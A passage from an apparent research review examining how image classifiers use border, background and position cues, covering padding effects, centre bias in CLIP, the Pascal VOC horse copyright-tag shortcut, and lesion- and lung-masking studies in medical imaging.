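These counts are based on equal weights, and training could compensate by giving more weight to what remains of the border. Mirroring the outermost pixels instead of adding zeros gives every pixel the same number of paths. When Alsallakh and colleagues made this change, their detector found lights near the boundary more easily. They expect the unequal counts to affect ImageNet classifiers less, because the objects are mostly away from the edge.

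Trained classifiers retain considerable information about position. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a small read-out layer to predict a map of horizontal position from a frozen network's features. Its output correlated with the correct map at 0.93 for ResNet-152 and 0.74 for VGG16, compared with 0.01 when the layer worked directly from the image. Removing the padding from VGG16 reduced the correlation to 0.38. Removing padding also disrupts a network that was trained with it, so they trained small networks from the start with different kinds of padding or none. The correlation was 0.41 with zeros, 0.21 with mirrored pixels and 0.20 without padding.

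*Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) identified filters that specialise in detecting padding, and estimated that they make up at least 1.5 to 3% of the filters in deep convolutional networks. These findings don't show how much position affects the label.

### Networks that learn from misplaced evidence

Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether networks use information about position, as well as whether they retain it. They trained small networks to report whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. The correct answer does not depend on how high the blocks are in the image, but in the training images one class was always near the top and the other near the bottom. They then tested the networks on images with the same placement and on images with the placement reversed.

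| Treatment of the edge | Same placement | Reversed placement |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With no padding or the usual padding, the networks relied almost entirely on height. The wider padding lets every part of the kernel pass over every pixel, so these networks could not use height and had to learn the order of the colours. The problem therefore arises when some pixels miss part of the kernel, not from the zeros themselves. The test also shows that a network will use position if position predicts the label in training. ImageNet's centring is a different kind of bias because it applies to nearly all classes, so it does little to predict the label. It could still leave a network with little training in recognising objects near the edge.

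In *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, Szabó and Horváth (2023) examined this lack of practice. They pasted handwritten digits onto ImageNet photographs and trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that label every pixel, to find and identify the digits. They trained some networks with digits only in the central 30% of the frame's width and height, and others with digits only near the edges. The whole digit was always visible.

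| Training position | Average loss, digits in the centre | Average loss, digits near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.00041 | 6.97 |
| Edge | 0.00069 | 0.00042 |

Testing the networks on digits in the other position increased the loss more than 16,000-fold for those trained on central digits, but only 1.9-fold for those trained on digits at the edge. The first ratio is so large partly because the loss started close to zero. But networks trained at the edge also had to learn to recognise digits despite the padding, which is absent in the centre. Networks trained at the centre never had to learn this. With wrap-around padding, which leaves the image without an edge, the loss stayed below 0.002 in every position tested, even for networks trained only on central digits. The failure therefore required both centred training images and padding with zeros.

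Szabó and Horváth then tested ready-made ImageNet classifiers on 100 photographs, each shifted until the object touched the boundary. Whatever left the frame on one side re-entered on the other. ResNet-50 got only 5% of the shifted photographs right, compared with 72.1% on the ordinary test set. A version trained on shifted photographs got 61%, and one with wrap-around padding got 65%.

A fall of 67 points is hard to reconcile with the few points that ResNet-50 lost when Fatima and colleagues moved an object to the corner. The shifting itself may explain much of the fall, because a large shift cuts the photograph in two and joins opposite edges inside the frame. Szabó and Horváth argue that this seam isn't responsible, since small shifts also create one and barely change the prediction. But a small shift leaves the seam near the border, while a large one moves it towards the middle. The repairs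 are also less convincing than they look, because a network with wrap-around padding receives almost the same input after the shift as before, and the other repaired network had trained on photographs with seams. Neither result shows how well these networks would recognise a jay photographed at the edge of the frame.

### A centre preference without zero padding

Padding can't be the only cause, because models without it can favour the centre too. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP and related models, most of which use vision transformers. Each photograph showed a small object on, under or beside a piece of furniture, and the model had to pick the one description out of four that named both. All 17 models were less accurate when the object was under or beside the furniture than when it was on top, by 17.5 to 56 percentage points. OpenAI's larger CLIP model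 fell from 94.2% to 76.7%.

When the object was off-centre, several models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because they chose the description that named only the furniture. The test therefore measures whether a model takes account of an object at the side when a larger one is in the middle, which is harder than recognising the object alone. Objects on and under a table may also differ in size and visibility. Chew and colleagues controlled for this by placing single objects of fixed size in the middle or the outer ring of a grid on textured backgrounds. The models still did worse on objects in the outer ring.

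They traced the loss to the step that combines the patches, which a class token performs in many of these models. In an example with a bottle and a wall socket near a table, the class token drew mostly on the table, while other parts of the final layer still drew on the bottle and the socket, so the model retained the information but hardly used it. Drawing a red outline around detected objects improved off-centre accuracy by up to 40 points in one model but lowered it by 10 in another, so it is not a reliable fix.

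This is consistent with the finding that transformers are less affected than ResNets when an object is near the edge, since they can still be affected to some degree. Yung and colleagues found CLIP slightly more robust to an object's location than a ResNet-50 with higher ImageNet accuracy, but their images contained one prominent object and no furniture to compete with it.

### Sufficient pixels at the border

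The evidence for the border comes from the small sufficient sets of pixels that Carter and colleagues found. Their search starts with the whole image and repeatedly hides the pixel whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence least. Once every pixel is hidden, it restores them in reverse order until the confidence reaches a chosen threshold.

For an ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, this would take about 4 billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues therefore used gradients to approximate it. Let Mᵢ be 1 if pixel i is hidden and 0 if it is visible, and let f be the classifier's confidence in its original label. At each step they calculate

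$$\frac{\partial}{\partial M_i}\, f\big(x\odot(1-M)\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its own entry in 1 − M. They hide the 100 remaining pixels with the highest values, whose removal should raise the confidence most or lower it least. About 900 steps hide the whole image. The approximation may miss the smallest set, but they run the classifier on every final set to confirm that it is sufficient.

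At a threshold of 90%, an Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the pixels on average. Across 1,000 validation photographs, these pixels were concentrated along the borders. In a photograph of a pizza, they lay on the plate's outline and the table, and in photographs of street signs, they lay in the sky.

Carter and colleagues also kept the 10% of pixels that the search had hidden last in each photograph, set the rest to zero and trained new networks on the result. As a control, they trained other networks on a random 10% of each photograph's pixels.

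| Network | Trained and tested on full images | Trained on full images, tested on selected 10% | Trained and tested on selected 10% | Trained and tested on random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 77.2% | 73.9% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 45.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

When retrained on images with 90% of the pixels removed, an Inception v3 loses only 6 points of accuracy and a ResNet-50 about 10. But most of the remaining accuracy doesn't depend on which pixels are kept. A random 10% is about as many pixels as in a 95 by 95 picture, and they are spread over the object as well as the border. The selected pixels may also have an unfair advantage, because the search chose them to support the first network's answer. Their arrangement can reveal that answer to the new network, even if their colours add little. The training results therefore show how redundant photographs are,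 but provide much less evidence about the border.

### Whether the search favours the border

Carter and colleagues found that one cluster of border pixels was an artefact of how their search broke ties. On CIFAR-10, the pixels selected for a ResNet20 gathered along the bottom edge. When hiding any of several pixels gave the same confidence, the search always chose between them in the same way. After the researchers added a tiny amount of random noise to break the ties, the selected pixels lay mostly in the middle.

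This correction doesn't apply directly to ImageNet, where they used the gradient search and a different network. However, they also ran the gradient search on CIFAR-10, and unlike the exact search, it found sufficient sets near the edges. They explain that an image has many sufficient sets and the two searches find different ones. All of these sets are valid, so the border pixels are sufficient. But where the sets lie depends partly on the search, so the concentration along ImageNet's borders doesn't by itself show that the classifier prefers borders.

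The gradient search may favour the border because the classifier is less sensitive there. Suppose that hiding a central pixel would change the confidence by 1 unit, up or down depending on which other pixels are visible, and that hiding a border pixel would change it by 0.1. The search always hides the pixels whose removal would raise the confidence most, so a central pixel goes as soon as hiding it would raise the confidence. A border pixel whose removal would raise the confidence stays until no pixels with a larger positive effect are left. Carter and colleagues noticed that the pixels with the greatest influence on the prediction were often among the first to disappear, which fits this explanation. Repeating the search on a network with mirrored padding, which evens out the number of paths, would help to test it.

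### What this means for the thesis's answer

Palacio Bustamante rejected the idea of a preference for the centre because the checkerboards in his reconstructions had the same spacing all the way to the edges. However, an evenly spaced grid can coexist with a weaker border. Alsallakh and colleagues found a checkerboard in the path counts of a ResNet, and zero padding reduces these counts near the edges.

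His five classifiers also differ in how easily they could learn a preference for the centre. As Kayhan and van Gemert explain, AlexNet and VGG networks end in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for every position in the last feature map. These layers can give the middle more weight directly. ResNet-50 and Inception v3 average over all positions, so they would have to rely on earlier layers and the padding to favour the middle. The checkerboards were strong in one network of each kind and faint in the other, so their strength doesn't follow this difference.

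If his answer means that classifiers also use the borders, the sufficient pixel sets support it. If it means that position makes no difference, the experiments that move objects contradict it, although for a plainly trained ResNet-50 the difference is only a few points. These experiments test whether a classifier recognises a jay in the corner. Testing whether it uses the leaves in the corner when the jay is in the middle would require altering equal areas of background at different distances from the centre.

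## What the measurements say about spurious cues

The measurements so far show where in a photograph a classifier finds its evidence. A researcher looking for spurious cues also needs to know whether that evidence will be reliable in new photographs, and its location isn't enough to determine this. The table gives invented examples for a jay.

| | Link with jays likely to hold elsewhere | Link peculiar to the collection |
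|---|---|---|
| On the bird | Barred blue wing | Ring on the leg, if many of the photographs come from one ringing project |
| In the background | Oak leaves | Watermark of a website about jays |

Strictly, the oak leaves are a spurious cue too, because "jay" names a bird, not a tree. But jays live among oaks, so the leaves will often help a classifier. The leg ring would count as foreground in every measurement of objects against backgrounds, yet it's as unreliable a cue as the watermark.

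A classifier may also ignore a cue in its training data. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) therefore distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which a model uses.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

The best-known shortcut in an image classifier relied on a cue near the edge of the frame. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported it, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined it further. Both papers compared two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes.

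The older type, a Fisher vector classifier, describes many small patches by their edges and summarises the descriptions for a linear classifier. It makes separate summaries for the whole image, three strips and four quarters, so it can learn to use features from a particular part of the frame. The other is a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet and then on Pascal VOC photographs. The two were almost equally good at ranking photographs with a horse above those without, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

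To see what each one used, the researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the class score and passes it back through the layers, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If input i contributes zᵢⱼ to unit j, which has relevance Rⱼ, then

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

A unit with relevance 2 and two inputs that contribute 3 and 1 passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance stays the same at each step, so the pixel relevances add up to the class score.

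The network's relevance was on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was mostly in the bottom left corner, on a small copyright tag from a website of horse pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody seems to have noticed in years of using the benchmark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier returned "horse". Across the whole test set, the Fisher vector classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

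Finding the tag had required someone to look through the maps. To automate part of this, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the maps of each class by similarity. They shrank every map to 20 by 20 values and linked it to its nearest neighbours. If W is the table of links, with 1 for a linked pair and 0 otherwise, and D is a diagonal table with each map's number of links, the groups show up in the eigenvalues of

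$$L = D - W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For instance, four maps that form two separate pairs give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups are rarely completely separate, so Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L and looked for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

For the Fisher vector classifier, this produced four groups of horse photographs. The evidence was a horse and rider in one group, the hurdles of a show-jumping course in another, and the tag in the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. Grouping the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, which covers few of their pixels but receives much of the relevance.

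### The ratio of relevance outside and inside the box

Bach and colleagues also reduced the maps to one number per photograph. With P_in and P_out as the pixels inside and outside the object's bounding box, the outside-inside relevance ratio is

$$\mu=\frac{\frac{1}{|P_{out}|}\sum_{q\in P_{out}}R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{in}|}\sum_{p\in P_{in}}R_p}$$

The ratio corrects for area, as concentration does, and a low value means that the classifier relies mainly on the object. The deep network generally had lower ratios than the Fisher vector classifier. Its training on ImageNet probably contributed to this, as Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge, so the difference can't be attributed to architecture alone.

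The ratio doesn't distinguish between background cues such as a copyright tag and a lake. The Fisher vector classifier's highest ratios were for boats and aeroplanes, because it relied on water and sky. Water is reasonable evidence for a boat, but it doesn't help when the boat is ashore. When Lapuschkin and colleagues showed this classifier a shipwreck on land, it returned "aeroplane". Bach and colleagues name indoor furniture as the next group with high ratios. They don't mention horses in either group, although the horse class had the most obviously worthless cue, the copyright tag.

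An average over a class can easily hide such a cue. In an invented example, the box covers 40% of the frame and a fifth of the photographs have a tag.

| Photographs | Share of relevance outside the box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged (20%) | 70%, all on the tag | 1.56 |
| Untagged (80%) | 20% | 0.17 |
| Average | | 0.44 |

On average, the classifier appears to favour the object, even though the tag dominates a fifth of its decisions. Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged only over pixels with positive relevance. This makes the ratio more sensitive to a small, concentrated cue but doesn't identify the cue.

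The deep network also had a hidden cue at the image border. Bach and colleagues list aeroplanes among the classes for which it used the least context. But when Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its maps, one set of aeroplane photographs had strong relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network needed square images, so they had filled the missing strips by repeating the outermost pixels, which produced plain blue bands when the aeroplane was in flight.

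They tested the explanation by making the images square in five other ways. All five lowered the average aeroplane score, and random noise in the strips lowered it most. In photographs without an aeroplane, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network mostly recognised aeroplanes by the aeroplane itself, so this was a milder shortcut than the tag. But neither a low ratio nor an earlier inspection of the maps by eye had ruled it out.

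### Whether a tuned autoencoder would have revealed the tag

Palacio's method needs gradients from the classifier, so suppose a neural network had learned to rely on the tag as the Fisher vector classifier did. Suppose also that 5% of the photographs show horses, a fifth of those have a tag, and the tag fills 1% of the frame. The tag then appears in 1% of all photographs and makes up 0.01% of all pixels.

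If tuning raised the decoder's squared error from 0.0008 to 0.0048 everywhere except on the tag, the dataset average would be 0.0047996 instead of 0.0048. The in-class nMI would change just as little. The between-class nMI compares 25,000 random pairs of reconstructions, of which only two or three would have a tag in both pictures.

Measuring by region would hardly help. In a 224 by 224 image, the tag covers about 500 pixels, and the outermost of four rings of equal area covers about 12,500. Even if the tag lay entirely in that ring, it would fill only 4% of it, and only in the 1% of photographs that have the tag. A network could therefore depend on a border cue for one class without showing a measurable preference for the border.

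Accuracy averaged over all classes would be nearly as uninformative. If the network failed on every tagged horse once the tag was removed, accuracy on horses would drop by 20 percentage points, but the average would drop by only one.

Reconstructions might have revealed that the classifier relied on the tag. Erasing the tag would raise the classification error, so training would push the decoder to keep it. An intact tag in the corner would stand out in a reconstruction as heavily altered as AlexNet's, but it would not be evidence of reliance in one like VGG16's, where almost everything survives. The decoder might even strengthen the tag or draw traces of it on untagged horses, because either could lower the error.

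Classifiers could therefore have no regional preference, as Palacio Bustamante concluded, and still rely on a severe shortcut. He looked for a tendency across all photographs, whereas the tag mattered for some photographs of one class. His reconstructions would be more useful for finding shortcuts if a researcher mapped the damage in each photograph and grouped the maps within a class, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with relevance. The researcher would still need to test any suspicious patch by removing it and adding it elsewhere.

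### Skin images without the lesion

The region that should matter is easier to identify in medical images, because doctors have written down what they look for. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes known shortcuts such as chest drains or left-right markers on X-rays, and surgical ink on the skin.

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed the lesion from images used to diagnose melanoma, a skin cancer. They used 872 images from a teaching atlas and 2,594 from ISIC, a larger public archive. First they blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then covered it with a rectangle, and finally enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels, or 70% of the 299 by 299 image. They trained and tested an Inception v4 network on each version.

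Bissoto and colleagues scored the network by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. The AUC fell with each step, but even with the largest rectangle it stayed above 67%, the AUC of 157 German dermatologists who had assessed whole images. Entirely black images gave 50%, the same as guessing. The result also held when they trained the network on the archive and tested it on the atlas, so the two collections may share artefacts.

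The dermatologists had judged a different set of 100 images, so the comparison with them is rough. The position and size of the largest rectangle could also reveal a little medical information, because Bissoto and colleagues centred it on the lesion and enlarged it when a lesion needed more room. They trained a new network for each version, and did not test whether a network trained on whole images uses the surroundings.

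### Chest X-rays without the lungs

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) made five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection: the whole image, the lungs alone, the image without the lungs, and versions of the last two that used a bounding box instead of an exact outline of the lungs. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each version to detect five conditions, then tested them on all five versions.

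When training and test images were masked in the same way, the AUC for effusion (fluid around the lungs) was between 0.85 and 0.93. With the whole lung box blacked out, the lowest AUC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 on effusion and 0.60 on pneumonia, so the region outside the lungs seems to contain more information about these conditions than those three facts do.

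The networks trained on whole images are better evidence of what a normal classifier uses. For all five conditions, they did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone, where some scores were no better than chance. Part of this gap must come from the unfamiliar masks, since keeping only the exact shape of the lungs leaves most of the picture black. Scores rose sharply when the mask instead kept a bounding box around the lungs, which includes more of the surroundings.

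Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident to read 75 of the images. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which an image without lungs can still show. The networks had an advantage because they had trained on thousands of masked images, but the resident missed so many cases that the networks are unlikely to have relied mainly on ordinary medical signs.

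Some cues outside the lungs are legitimate. *MultiCOVID* points out that heart size can help distinguish lung diseases, whereas oxygen tubes and catheters may mislead a model. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* expects the AUC to fall to 0.5 on an unbiased dataset once the lungs are removed from the images. This standard makes sense only for diseases that have no visible signs elsewhere in the image.

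The same study by Sourget and colleagues includes a cue on the organ itself. They trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors compare the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup inside it. The networks' AUC was 0.68 on whole images, 0.78 on the disc alone, and 0.58 or less without the disc. Judged by region alone, the networks seem to rely on the right part of the image.

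Sourget and colleagues then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the images with glaucoma and left the healthy images unchanged. The AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. The network was apparently using the size of the disc, which by itself does not indicate glaucoma and differs between populations. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that outline objects. These models can trace an object correctly but still mislabel it when a correlated cue changes.

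### When the background is fair evidence

In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) argue that not every regular pairing of object and background is a spurious correlation. Some species are hard to tell apart without their surroundings, so a classifier that discards the background loses useful evidence. They therefore trained one classifier on a crop of the object and another on the whole photograph, then combined the two outputs. A ready-made detector found the object from a prompt such as "dog" or "mushroom".

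Two networks combined are usually more accurate than one, whatever their inputs, so the last two columns of the table provide an essential control by combining two classifiers of the same kind. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and for fungi they are averaged over classes.

| Photographs | Whole image | Object | Object and whole image | Two whole-image classifiers | Two object classifiers |
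|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ImageNet | 97.3 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| Hard ImageNet, unusual backgrounds | 81.3 | 85.9 | 88.8 | 82.9 | 86.6 |
| Dog breeds | 90.3 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 91.1 | 91.9 |
| Fungi | 43.2 | 43.1 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 47.2 |
| Spawrious | 43.2 | 91.3 | 43.0 | 40.0 | 94.6 |

Hard ImageNet consists of 15 ImageNet classes that usually appear in the same surroundings. On these classes, using the whole image adds about one point over two object classifiers, and about two points when the backgrounds are unusual. The detector was given the true label as its prompt on these photographs, which raises the scores in every column that uses the object. For fungi, the apparent five-point gain from context disappears because two whole-image classifiers do just as well.

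Another of their experiments provides better evidence about fungi. They gave the object classifier a written record of the habitat where the fungus was growing, rather than adding a second network, and accuracy rose from 44.0% to 48.2%. Habitat is plainly background, and it's the sort of evidence a mushroom expert would use.

They also report that combining the two views raised the accuracy of BioCLIP, a model trained on pictures of species, from 18.6% to 37.8% on fungi. The 37.8% doesn't fit the method they describe, which takes whichever of the two answers has the higher confidence. The combination can be right only where at least one answer is, so its accuracy can't exceed 35.5%, the sum of 18.6% for the whole image and 16.9% for the object.

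Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs in which each breed has one type of background in training and a different one in the test. The accuracy of the whole-image classifier falls sharply in the test. So does that of its combination with the object classifier, because Janouskova and colleagues chose the combining rule on pictures with the training backgrounds, which could not show that the background would become misleading. A more cautious rule, which uses the whole image only when the object classifier is unsure, kept an accuracy of 91.3%. Whether to use the background therefore depends on where the classifier will be used, which cannot be determined from the training images.

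### Isolating the object before classifying it

A more drastic remedy is to remove the background. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model to outline everything in an image. They put each outlined item on plain grey, enlarged it and passed it to CLIP, which needed no further training. They still had to choose which item to classify. They tried picking the item about which a group of five CLIP models was least uncertain, and also picking the item for which the true label received the highest probability.

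| Test | Whole image | Item chosen without the label | Item chosen with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |

The first two tests score the model on its worst combination of object and background. The last column is an upper limit, because choosing the item requires the true label. Rubinstein and colleagues use it only to separate errors in choosing the item from errors in recognising it. Without the label, isolation raises the score greatly on ImageNet-D but lowers it by three points on ImageNet-9, where CLIP already did well with the random backgrounds.

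They used the same method to check CounterAnimals, a test of spurious backgrounds. It compares photographs of animals in common surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, with photographs of them in rarer surroundings, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on the photographs with rarer surroundings, and still 8.5 points less accurate when the animals were cut out and placed on grey. More than half of the gap may therefore come from the animals being harder to recognise in those photographs, not from the background, although a cut-out can also keep traces of the light and the surroundings.

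On X-rays, isolating the lungs has helped less. *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* found that isolating the lungs lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 2%, while removing them hardly changed it. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, models trained on cropped lungs did slightly worse on patients from British hospitals, and two of them did slightly better on patients from other countries. The study attributes the drops in accuracy to the loss of shortcuts such as written annotations, but cropping also removes fair evidence about a patient's general health, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show which loss caused it.

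Masking everything outside an organ can't remove a cue that is also present inside it. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* blacked out everything except the lungs before training on the COVIDxB8 collection. A ResNet-50 still found 87% of the COVID-19 cases in that collection's test images, and 97% of its positive results were correct. On images from another collection, it found 64% of the cases, and 63% of its positive results were correct. The study suggests that the networks were responding to differences in contrast and noise between the sources of the images, which are present in every pixel of the lungs.
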